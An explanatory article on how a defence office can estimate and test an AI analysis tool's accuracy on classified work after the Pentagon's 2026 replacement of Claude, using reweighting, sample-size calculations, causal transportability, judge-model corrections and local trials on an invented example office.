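In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the model itself on many of its classified systems. It had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude varied. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, said that swapping one model for another was simple. But the Pentagon had to remove Claude's connections to other software one by one, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. In March, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the products used in operations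 in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In September, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved, but he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He also said that Maven had moved months earlier. His account is hard to reconcile with a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using the model in late September. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

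That was still the position in mid-November, but the courts could reopen the question. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

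If an office had tested a tool built on Claude and the model was then replaced, most of its results would no longer apply, because accuracy, refusal rates and time saved were measured with the old model. The share of errors that analysts correct may also change, even if the new model is equally accurate, because analysts learn where one model tends to go wrong and may keep checking for those mistakes while the new one makes others. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried people would rely too heavily on the new model at first.

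Results about the search can still hold if the search program, index and filters stay the same. Suppose an earlier test of the invented tool found that the right passage reached the model for 90% of analysts' questions. To meet the office's 85% requirement, the new model must answer more than 94% of those questions correctly, unless it can answer some of the other 10% from memory or by guessing. But in some tools, the language model rewrites the question before the search. Changing the model may then change which passages the search finds, so the 90% figure may no longer apply.

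The test questions and the answers that experienced analysts worked out for them don't depend on the model. If an office kept both and the documents haven't changed, retesting the tool with its new model takes much less effort than the first test did.

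## Predicting performance in the new setting from the demonstration data

An office can predict a tool's accuracy on its own work before testing it there, but only by assuming that something stays the same as in the demonstration. The simplest approach is to assume that the tool's accuracy on each type of document stays the same and only the mix of sources changes.

### Reweighting

Suppose that 10% of the questions in the invented office concern news, 30% official reports and 60% field messages. To reweight the demonstration result, multiply the accuracy on each type by that type's share of the office's work, then add:

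| Type of document | Accuracy | Share of demonstration | Share of office's work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 70% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| Official reports | 90% | 25% | 30% | 27.0 points |
| Short field messages | 60% | 5% | 60% | 36.0 points |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |

The prediction is 72.5%, almost 20 points below the 92% in the demonstration, although the tool hasn't changed. Pollsters make the same correction when a survey reaches too few young people.

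The office finds the shares by sorting a sample of analysts' recent questions by type. It doesn't need to know the right answers, and small sorting mistakes change the prediction little. For example, if the true shares were 50% field messages and 40% reports, the prediction would rise by three points. But the shares may change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, a 2026 paper, found that what people ask language models differs significantly over time, between groups of users and between places. The office should therefore sort a new sample when its work changes.

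Reweighting also needs the accuracy on each type, which the company has to supply. If the office knew only that 32 of the 400 answers were wrong, those could include all 20 answers about field messages or none of them, and the reweighted accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 99%. As Reynolds points out, no statistical method can recover the differences between types from an average alone.

### What 400 questions are worth

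The 72.5% is much less certain than the 92% was, because it relies so heavily on 20 questions. If *q* is a type's share of the new work, *a* the accuracy on it and *n* the number of questions tested, the variance of the prediction is the sum over all types of

*q*² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *n*

For field messages this is 0.36 × 0.24 / 20 = 0.00432, which is 98% of the total variance of 0.00440 for all three types. The square root of the total is 6.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 86%.

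The office's requirement of 85% is just inside that interval, but a method better suited to small samples puts the upper end at about 83%, so the requirement is at the edge of the plausible range. To reach 85% overall, the tool would have to answer about 81% of field-message questions correctly. A tool that accurate would get 12 or fewer out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.

Another way to express the loss of precision is the effective sample size, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish. Give each question a weight *w*, its type's share of the new work divided by its share of the demonstration. A news question gets 0.14, a report question 1.2 and a field-message question 12, so one question about a field message counts as much as 84 about news. If every answer has the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². A plain average of *n* answers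 has variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 400² / 3,030 ≈ 53

For this purpose, the 400 questions have an effective sample size of about 53. That figure is slightly too high because answers about field messages vary more than the others. About 45 questions drawn at random from the office's own work would give an equally narrow interval, without assuming that accuracy on each type of question stays the same.

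The company can improve the prediction without seeing anything classified. If it tested the model on 80 more questions about public field messages and accuracy stayed at 60%, the margin of error would fall from 13 points to 6, whereas another thousand questions about news would not reduce it.

### When accuracy within a type changes

Reweighting assumes that the tool will be as accurate on the office's field messages, news and reports as it was on public documents of the same type. New vocabulary can make this assumption false. If local codes such as BR14 reduced accuracy on field messages from 60% to 40%, overall accuracy would be 60.5% instead of 72.5%. Accuracy on official reports may also fall, since the model could have answered some questions about the public reports from memory.

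The prediction will also be too high if the office has a stricter rule for what counts as a right answer. If a tenth of the answers that the company accepted lack a date or unit name that the office requires, the prediction falls to about 65%. This problem is easier to fix than the vocabulary problem, because analysts can re-mark the company's saved answers by the office's rule. Re-marking doesn't fix the vocabulary problem, since the demonstration included no messages with the office's codes.

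Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) measured the error in such predictions in *Mandoline*. In one test, a program classified photographs of faces. Only 1% of the photographs with known answers were blurry, compared with 30% of the new ones. Reweighting by blurriness predicted the program's accuracy on the new photographs with an average error of 0.16 percentage points, but the researchers had created the difference in blurriness themselves, so they knew what it was.

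In a harder test, programs judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the new sentences came from a wider range of writing. The researchers had no simple label for that change, so they grouped the sentences by each program's predictions and how uncertain it was. Across eight programs, this incomplete correction reduced the average error in the estimated scores from 6.2 points to 3.6, and the largest error from 15.6 to 5.9.

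The choice of groups can matter a great deal. For another set of sentences, designed to catch programs that rely on shared words, grouping by shared words alone left an error of 16.9 points. Adding four more groupings cut it to 0.6. But each further division leaves fewer questions in each group. Splitting the 20 field-message questions by format, length and region would soon leave groups of one or two.

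Some differences don't appear in any grouping. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that reweighting can then give estimates that are too optimistic. A missing factor biases the prediction only if it both affects accuracy and differs between the settings. They derive a limit on the bias:

largest bias = ρ × *C*<sub>Y</sub> × *C*<sub>D</sub> × σ × ν

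σ² is the variation between right and wrong answers that remains within the known groups, and ν² is the average squared weight. In the invented example they are 0.068 and 7.6. *C*<sub>Y</sub>² is the share of the remaining variation that the missing factor would explain. *C*<sub>D</sub>² is the proportion by which the missing factor would raise the average squared weight, and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how closely its two effects are correlated. If *C*<sub>Y</sub>² and *C*<sub>D</sub>² are both 10% and ρ is 1, the bias is at most about 7 points. The prediction would then be between 65% and 80%, before allowing for chance.

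The 10% figures are guesses, because nobody can measure a factor from data that leave it out. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing them by comparison with known factors. Document type, for example, explains only about 8% of the variation between right and wrong answers in the demonstration, yet ignoring it makes the prediction 19.5 points too high, because field messages are twelve times as common in the office's work as in the demonstration.

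The limit also requires that every kind of case in the new setting could have appeared in the old one. The demonstration included no analysts' questions, so reweighting its data cannot give them any weight.

### Source types the demonstration never included

The same difficulty arises when a whole type of document is missing from the demonstration. Suppose that 20% of the office's questions concern intercepted messages, which are missing, and that the tool answers the other 80% with the predicted accuracy of 72.5%. If it gets every question about intercepts wrong, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 72.5% = 58%. If it gets every one right, overall accuracy is 58% + 20% = 78%. The demonstration data provide no basis for narrowing that range.

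The office can easily hide this range by accident. If it leaves intercepts out of its spreadsheet and rescales the other shares to 100%, it gets 72.5% again. The office is then assuming, probably without noticing, that the tool will do as well on intercepts as on everything else.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. When evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range, an idea they take from the economist Charles Manski. Even the best case here, 78%, is below the 85% in the use claim, so the office can doubt the claim without learning anything about intercepts. If it needed only 70%, the answer would depend on the intercepts, and testing some would be worthwhile.

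These limits don't account for chance, however. Using the interval of 59% to 86% for the tested types widens the range to roughly 48% to 88%. That range includes 85%, so the office hasn't proved that the model will fail, though it has good reason to expect it.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If experts are confident that the tool will answer between 40% and 90% of questions about intercepts correctly, the range for overall accuracy becomes 66% to 76%. They would need more than a general impression that intercepts resemble field messages to justify those figures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example of how misleading such an impression can be. It compared the prompts in two public tests of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and only 0.057 for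 similarity to the real queries. Some gap is unsurprising because most real users aren't asking for anything harmful, but the paper's conclusion that a benchmark result needs an explicit assumption to link it to use applies more widely.

### Marking where the settings differ

Reweighting by document type makes sense only if document type is the reason the results would differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a method for working out which results can be carried over from one setting to another, a property they call transportability. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then adds a node labelled S at each variable where the two settings may differ. Leaving out an S assumes that the process behind that variable works the same way in both settings, so if every variable has an S, nothing carries over.

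They note that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing threats looks prudent, and stating an assumption invites criticism. An office can do the same if it lists twenty differences between a demonstration and its own work, then uses the 92% figure anyway.

The theory mainly concerns causal effects, so it suits the question of how much a tool helps people. Suppose the company also ran a trial that randomly assigned people to answer questions with or without the tool. The tool raised the share of correct final answers by 10 percentage points on news and 5 on official reports, but lowered it by 5 on field messages because people trusted the tool's misreadings. The average gain across the demonstration's mix of these texts was 8 points.

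If the settings differ only in their documents, the diagram is:

tool use → right final answer ← document type ← S

There is no S pointing directly at the final answer, so the effect for each type of document stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the effect in the new setting can then be calculated with this formula:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

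The star marks the new setting, *z* is the type of document, and do(*x*) means that an experimenter decided who used the tool. For the office, the average effect is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.5 points, so the tool would do slight harm there even though it helped considerably in the trial. The office can calculate this from the trial results and a count of its own documents by type.

Now suppose that the office's messages contain codes that the tool can't read, and that nobody recorded this difference as part of the document type. The diagram needs another S:

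tool use → right final answer ← S

The tool's effect on field messages could be −5 points, as in the trial, or −20. Both values are consistent with the trial's results and the office's count of its documents, so the office can't calculate which is correct from those data. It would have to measure how its analysts perform on field messages with and without the tool.

Reweighting results by something that merely accompanies the real cause is a mistake. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. Language skills differ between the cities, but only age affects how people respond to the treatment. If the cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in language skills at each age, the result carries over unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the ages differ, some adjustment may be necessary. Data on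 skill, treatment and outcome look the same in both cases.

In the invented example, the tool might do badly on short public messages because they are full of abbreviations. If the office's messages are short only because its reporting form has few boxes, reweighting by length would wrongly predict a fall in accuracy. Someone who knows why the office's messages are short has to decide whether to reweight by length. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method depends on such knowledge, and an office that lacks it may draw the diagram incorrectly.

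### Estimating accuracy without right answers

An office can easily collect its analysts' questions and run the tool on them. Working out the right answers takes much more work, so a method that could predict performance without them would be valuable.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) predicts a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. For the invented tool, which was 92% accurate in the demonstration, the office would find the confidence level that 92% of the demonstration answers exceed. It would then run the tool on its own questions, and if 70% of those answers exceeded the same level, the predicted accuracy would be 70%. Across several datasets, mostly of images, the method's predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

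This kind of prediction fails when the tool's confidence stops tracking its accuracy, as happened with the Air Force's missile recogniser. No refinement can remove this weakness entirely, because, as the 2016 paper *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* explains, predicting performance in a new setting is impossible without assumptions about that setting. Two offices might have identical documents and questions but different rules for what "likely" means. The tool would give both offices the same answers with the same confidence, so any method that uses only those answers and confidence levels must give both the same estimate. But the tool's accuracy would differ between the offices, so at least one estimate would be wrong.

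Every method relies on an assumption about how the new setting differs from the demonstration. According to the 2022 paper *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, one method is based on the assumption that only the inputs change, while another requires knowing how common each right answer is in the new setting. An office should identify the assumption it is making before it looks at the estimate.

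Across models, accuracy on new data often follows a straight-line relationship with accuracy on old data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, a 2024 paper, found that for models trained further on question answering, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line. An office may therefore be able to estimate the line without knowing the right answers to its own questions, by running several models on them and counting how often the models agree.

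On four sets of images, this method's estimates were off by about 2% to 15% on average, compared with 17% to 32% when researchers used the raw rate of agreement. For three of the four sets, the researchers had excluded shifts on which agreement didn't follow a clear line. An office could apply the same filter, since it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but the filter might exclude the office's own case and leave it without an estimate. The office would also need several suitable models on the classified network.

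Recent results for large language models are less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers from the same model to each question. Models that gave the same answer more often were more likely to be right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that on some financial questions, models gave the same wrong answer however the researchers varied the question. No measure of agreement can detect such errors, so a tool that always misread BR14 in the same way would look perfectly reliable.

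Better methods reduce the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, also from 2026, tested one on questions in languages other than those used to set it up. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. However, the change of language removed the method's mathematical guarantee.

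A language model can also mark the tool's answers. Suppose it marks the 400 demonstration answers and accepts 350 of the 368 right ones (95%) and 6 of the 32 wrong ones (19%). It then accepts 75% of the tool's answers to the office's questions. If *t* is the tool's true accuracy on the office's questions, 0.75 = 0.95*t* + 0.19(1 − *t*), so *t* is about 74%.

The 2025 paper *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, if the judge's error rates stay the same, this kind of correction remains unbiased when the tool's accuracy changes between settings, while most alternatives become biased. Only 32 wrong answers are available for estimating how often the judge accepts wrong answers, so that rate is very uncertain. This uncertainty alone widens the 74% estimate to a range of about 66% to 77%. More seriously, a judge without information about the office's codes will probably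 accept more wrong answers about them than it did in the demonstration.

Confidence scores are more useful for choosing which answers people should check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper, proposes dividing answers into groups by confidence, having people mark a sample from each, and weighting the results by group size. Poor confidence scores make the accuracy estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the accuracy figures come from human marks.

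### Calculating on the classified network

The office's source mix may itself be classified, since it can reveal what the office collects. Cleared staff can still do all of these calculations on the classified network by combining the source mix with item-level results that the company supplies as a plain table. Rules on classified information mainly restrict its movement to less protected networks. They generally allow unclassified files to move the other way, although administrators usually require an approved transfer route and a scan for malicious code. Before any transfer, the office should check its local transfer rules and its contract with the company.

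If the office has every question, it can also group them in its own way. For instance, it could separate questions that depend on one passage from those that require several, without telling the company why that difference matters.

The predicted accuracy may need the same protection as the mix. If the office tells the company that it expects 72.5% accuracy, the company can use the tool's known accuracy on news, reports and field messages to calculate that field messages make up between 58% and 64% of the office's work. If the office wants a better tool, it can keep the prediction to itself and ask the company to improve the tool's results on public field messages.

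## Testing the system inside the classified environment

Predicting classified performance from an unclassified demonstration requires assumptions about what stays the same, and a local test can check them. An office should start from the demonstration and change as little as possible at each step, so that it can tell what caused any drop in performance. If it just installs the tool, lets analysts try it and counts the right answers, it won't know whether a low score came from a faulty installation, unfamiliar documents or vague questions, which each need a different fix.

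The invented office's tests gave these results:

| Test | What changed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | | 368 of 400 (92%) |
| Same questions on the installed system | The system | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Random sample of analysts' questions | The documents, the questions and the people asking | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Analysts answering with the tool | People check and correct the answers | 160 of 200 (80%) |
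| Analysts answering without the tool | No tool | 156 of 200 (78%) |

### Rerunning the demonstration questions

Cleared staff first copy the company's 400 questions and public documents onto the classified network. They index those documents separately, ask the questions in their original wording and grade the answers by the company's rule. The system answers 352 questions correctly, down from 368 in the demonstration. Because the questions and documents are unchanged, the drop must come from the installed system or from chance.

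Chance matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. With the company's item-level results, the office can compare the runs question by question. Suppose 24 answers went from right to wrong and eight went from wrong to right. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so 24 against eight suggests a real loss. The standard error of the change is

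√(24 + 8 − 16²/400) / 400 = 1.4 percentage points,

which puts the loss between about 1 and 7 points. If the office had only the two totals, the interval would run from just below zero to about 8 points, and the office couldn't rule out that nothing had changed. Some fall is also likely if the company had presented the best of several runs, because even an identical copy would probably not be so lucky again.

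Engineers can investigate the 24 newly wrong answers by restoring one setting at a time, such as the company's instructions or its text limit, and asking those questions again. They can also add the public documents to the office's full collection and repeat all 400 questions. If the score falls further, the larger collection is probably the cause.

The rerun takes hardly any expert time because the right answers already exist. If the installed tool had answered only 250 questions correctly, the office could have stopped testing and called in the engineers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI systems, similarly tells evaluators to consider whether compressing or converting a model for another platform has changed its performance. But the manual as issued doesn't apply to generative AI, so it wouldn't cover the hypothetical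 tool.

### Sampling analysts' own questions

Next, the office draws 200 questions at random from everything its analysts asked over a recent period. If analysts don't normally write their questions down, they can record them for a few weeks. Asking analysts to submit questions from memory would be easier, but people tend to remember the unusual ones. For each question, the tool should search only the documents the office held when the analyst asked it, because a later report may state the answer.

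The tool gets 150 of the 200 right, or 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. The 85% in the use claim is above that interval, so the installed tool doesn't meet the requirement. The result is close to the 72.5% the office predicted by reweighting, but luck may explain part of the agreement. The prediction assumed that only the source mix would change, and the rerun had already shown that the installed system was worse than the demonstrated one.

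The 13-point drop from 88% to 75% could still have several causes, because the documents, the questions and the people asking them all changed at once. Two more runs can separate these causes. In the first, a colleague who knows the subject rewrites each question in full, with places and dates, and the tool answers again. Any gain shows how much vague questions lowered the score. In the second, staff give the model the right passages by hand, so any remaining errors come from the model's reading and not from the search. Both runs can use the reference answers that experts have already written.

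The interval of 69% to 81% assumes that the 200 questions are independent of each other. If one analyst asked ten of them, they probably share a subject, a way of writing and a set of access permissions, and the tool will tend to get them right or wrong together. The tenth question from her therefore adds less information than a first question from someone else. The usual correction divides the number of questions by the design effect:

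design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per analyst, and ρ measures how similar one analyst's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.1. If 20 analysts asked ten questions each, the design effect is 1.9, the 200 questions are worth about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 67% to 83%. If four analysts asked 50 each, the design effect is 5.9, the 200 questions are worth about 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 60% to 90%. The same 150 right answers would then no longer rule out 85%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because four people are too few to show how much analysts differ.

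A few questions from each of many analysts are therefore better than many questions from a few enthusiasts. Questions about the same event cause the same problem, even when different people ask them.

### Comparing analysts with and without the tool

The 75% figure describes the tool's answers before anyone has checked them. To learn whether the tool helps, the office has to compare analysts who use it with analysts who don't. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this an uplift study, which measures how much the AI improved performance on a task. It recommends that defence organisations adopt such studies as standard practice.

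The hypothetical office takes 400 new questions and randomly assigns half of them to be answered with the tool. Each analyst answers some questions with the tool and some without it, so the results for one method can't come only from the most skilled people. Nobody answers the same question twice, because they would remember it. When analysts work without the tool, they use their ordinary search program, and everyone gets the same amount of time. Markers see only the final answers and don't know which ones involved the tool.

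Analysts get 160 of 200 right with the tool and 156 without it. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval of about −6 to +10, so the office has neither established a benefit nor ruled out harm. Analysts using the tool scored higher than the tool alone, presumably because they corrected some of its mistakes. But analysts without the tool scored 78%, so those corrections may only have brought them back to the score they would have had anyway.

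A larger trial wouldn't necessarily help. If the true gain is 2 points, the office would need about 6,500 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no office is likely to run a trial that large. A 10-point gain would need about 220 in each group, which is only slightly more than the trial had. Before the trial, the office should decide on the smallest gain that would make the tool worth its cost.

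That gain could also be in speed. If analysts were equally accurate with the tool but finished in half the time, the office might well want it. The office would then have to show that the tool doesn't reduce accuracy by more than some small amount, say 3 points. This trial can't show that, because its interval includes losses of up to 6 points.

The software should save each of the tool's answers before the analyst edits it. The office can then use those records to count the right answers that analysts changed to wrong ones and the errors they corrected, both of which affect team accuracy.

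### How many questions the office needs

Suppose the company repairs the tool and the office wants to test the 85% requirement again. The office wants a tool at exactly 85% to pass no more than 5% of the time, and a tool that is truly at 90% to pass 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the requirement and *p*<sub>1</sub> the true accuracy, the number of questions is approximately

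*n* = [(1.645√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

Showing that the tool's accuracy exceeds 85%, if its true accuracy is 90%, takes about 283 questions, of which it must answer at least 251 (88.7%) correctly. With only 200 questions, a tool with 90% true accuracy would fail more than a third of the time. The earlier sample of 200 was large enough only because the tool fell so far short.

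The number of questions needed rises quickly as the true accuracy gets closer to the requirement. If the repaired tool is truly at 87%, the office needs about 1,900 questions to have the same chance of showing that it exceeds 85%. Clustering also raises the number. With ten questions per analyst and a ρ of 0.1, the office needs about 540 questions instead of 283, and they must come from 54 analysts, more than many offices have.

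Some errors are serious enough to need their own limit, separate from the average error rate. The office might define a severe error as an answer that places friendly troops in the wrong town, and require that fewer than 1% of answers contain one. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no severe errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials. So 299 trials with no severe errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To let the tool pass with one severe error at the same confidence level, the office would have to plan for 473 trials.

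These trials have to be a random sample of real work, because 299 easy questions would show very little. Severe errors may occur mainly in rare situations that a random sample would hardly include, such as two units with nearly the same name. The office can write extra questions about those situations, as long as it reports them separately from the 299.

### Marking answers with few cleared experts

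A local test mainly requires expert time. Two experts with access to all the relevant compartments would need about 133 hours in total if each spent 20 minutes on each of 200 questions. They should write each reference answer before they see the tool's answer, since a fluent wrong answer can sway even an expert.

Experts also disagree about which answers to accept. Suppose two of them mark the same 200 answers, each accepts 150, and they agree on 180, or 90%. Two people who each accepted 75% of the answers at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (90 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

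A third expert can settle the 20 disputed answers, or the office can report the range. Both experts accepted 140 answers, and at least one accepted 160, so the tool's accuracy is between 70% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. The dispute doesn't affect the decision here, because even 80% is below the 85% threshold. If the two figures fell on either side of 85%, a clearer marking rule would help the office more than another hundred questions.

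DefenseScoop (2024) described how Scale AI planned to test language models for the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Testers can check an image recogniser's labels against known answers, but a language model might give five answers that are all broadly accurate yet differ in meaning. Scale planned to create "holdout" test sets, which developers can't train on, with help from people inside the department.

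The correct answers to some questions become known only later, or never. If the tool predicts that a convoy will cross a river by Friday, the office can check on Saturday, but it may never learn what the convoy's commander intended. Dropping such questions would make the test easier. If 20 of 200 questions stay unresolved, the overall accuracy could be anywhere in a 10-percentage-point range, depending on how the tool did on those 20. The office can report that range and separately ask experts whether the tool described the available evidence correctly and identified what was missing.

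Late answers can also be a biased sample. If the tool reports a launcher near a bridge, someone may send a drone to look, and the office soon learns whether the tool was right. If the tool reports no launcher, probably nobody looks. The office then discovers false alarms much more often than missed launchers, and a score that uses only confirmed cases gives the wrong balance between them. To avoid this, the office has to check a random sample of the negative reports too.

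### Combining machine and expert marks

A language model can mark thousands of answers while an expert marks a few, but its marks may be systematically too generous or too strict. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of expert marks to measure that error and remove it. Let *f* be the machine's mark and *y* the expert's mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The machine marks *N* answers, and both the machine and the experts mark another *n*. Then:

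estimated accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ*f*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − *f*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The first term is the machine's result on the large set. The second is the average difference between the experts and the machine on the small set.

Suppose the machine marks 2,000 of the tool's answers to analysts' questions and accepts 81% of them. On the 200 answers that experts have also marked, it accepts 162 and the experts accept 150. The correction is (150 − 162)/200 = −6 percentage points, so the estimated share of all 2,000 answers that experts would accept is 81% − 6% = 75%.

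The variance of the estimate is Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*. If the machine accepted 16 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected four that they accepted, the variance is 0.00008 + 0.00048 = 0.00056. The interval is then about 70% to 80%, compared with 69% to 81% from the expert marks alone. Without the machine, experts would have to mark about 335 answers to get the same precision. The gain is useful but modest because the machine and the experts disagreed on a tenth of the answers. Most of the variance comes from the small expert sample, so having the machine mark another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval.

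The expert-marked answers must be a random sample from the same work as the 2,000. If the experts marked only answers about news, on which the machine is rarely wrong, the correction would be close to zero and the office would report about 81%. Experts can mark more of the difficult types of answer, but only if the office knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the marks accordingly.

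In prediction-powered inference, experts measure the machine's errors on the office's own answers, so the method doesn't assume that the machine's error rates are the same as in the demonstration, as a correction based on those rates would. A machine that has no information about BR14 will make more marking errors, which widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. If the machine's marks are bad enough, the interval can be wider than the one from expert marks alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the machine's marks less weight when they agree poorly with the experts' marks.

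### Substitutes for classified material

An office can save its experts some work, and let uncleared engineers take part, by testing the tool on material that resembles its own. Department of Defense rules permit this, since the independent test data that *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires can be real, synthetic or both. The data must represent operational conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must not share them with the developer or reuse anything from the training, validation or ordinary test data. If the office gives the developer substitute material to help fix the tool, it therefore can't also use that material for the independent test.

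Declassified documents are the closest match in style, since people like the office's own staff wrote them for the same purpose. Testing on them can show whether the tool can handle real message formats, abbreviations and bad typing. But most are decades old, so their equipment, place names and codes are out of date. Before release, reviewers also black out names and sources, which a tool often needs to connect two reports. A language model may also have learned the documents in training after an archive published them, so the office should repeat the check with the documents removed.

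Synthetic messages, which people or software make up, come with known answers, so the office doesn't need experts to work them out or have to wait for events to reveal them. The office can also change one feature at a time. For example, it could write 100 messages in plain English, then replace the place names with invented codes and measure how far accuracy falls. It could also plant one false report among five true ones. Tests like these are good for finding the causes of errors and for rehearsing rare, severe ones.

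Synthetic messages are much less useful for estimating overall accuracy, because they contain only the difficulties that their author thought of, in the proportions the author chose. If a language model writes them, they will probably be tidier than real messages and easier for a similar model to read.

Look-alike material is real unclassified text from a comparable activity, such as messages from a military exercise or an ambulance dispatcher's log. Because nobody wrote it to test a tool, it contains natural mistakes, repetition and gaps. A dispatcher's log could show whether the tool can follow an event through 50 terse updates, but not whether it can distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry. The log is also unlikely to contain false reports planted by an opponent.

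The office can use a local test to check how good a substitute is. Suppose it runs three versions of the tool on its 200 real questions and on 200 questions about look-alike messages. If the same version scores best on both sets and accuracy drops by similar amounts, the company can reasonably use the look-alike set to choose between repairs. Three versions are little evidence, though. A repair can also raise the score on a substitute without helping with the real messages, so the office still has to test the repaired tool on fresh questions of its own. It should also have the substitute material reviewed before release, because a very accurate imitation of classified reporting may reveal something about the original.

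### The tests governments are building

Few offices have the staff to build all of this alone, and American agencies have started to look for shared tools. In January 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency published its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information*, which sought companies' ideas for testing AI across NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS. The agency was collecting suggestions, not buying tools. It wanted automated tests that continue from development through daily use.

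In March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a solicitation called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, its two parts are a method for building benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and a harness to run and score the tests. The harness must work on unclassified networks, classified clouds and air-gapped systems.

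Several of the requirements match steps in the invented office's local test. The harness has to support trials of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The notice, which Michael Peck quotes in Military Times, says evaluators must find out whether human-AI teams do better than "either humans or AI alone". By that standard, the invented tool's 80% is a success only if it clearly beats the analysts' own 78%.

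The harness must also simulate overloaded or broken networks in a controlled, repeatable way. All the office's tests described above assumed a working connection. A tool that scores 75% at headquarters may be useless to a unit whose link drops every few minutes. Testers can measure this by repeating the questions with the link restricted.

The government wants benchmarks with realistic tasks, clear scoring rules and resistance to gaming, and it wants vendors to set baselines with open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Open models suit this purpose because anyone can run the same copy on any network. If an open model scored 70% on an unclassified version of a benchmark and 50% on the secret version, evaluators would learn how much harder the secret version is, at least for that model. They could then compare other models' drops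 in score with that 20-point drop.

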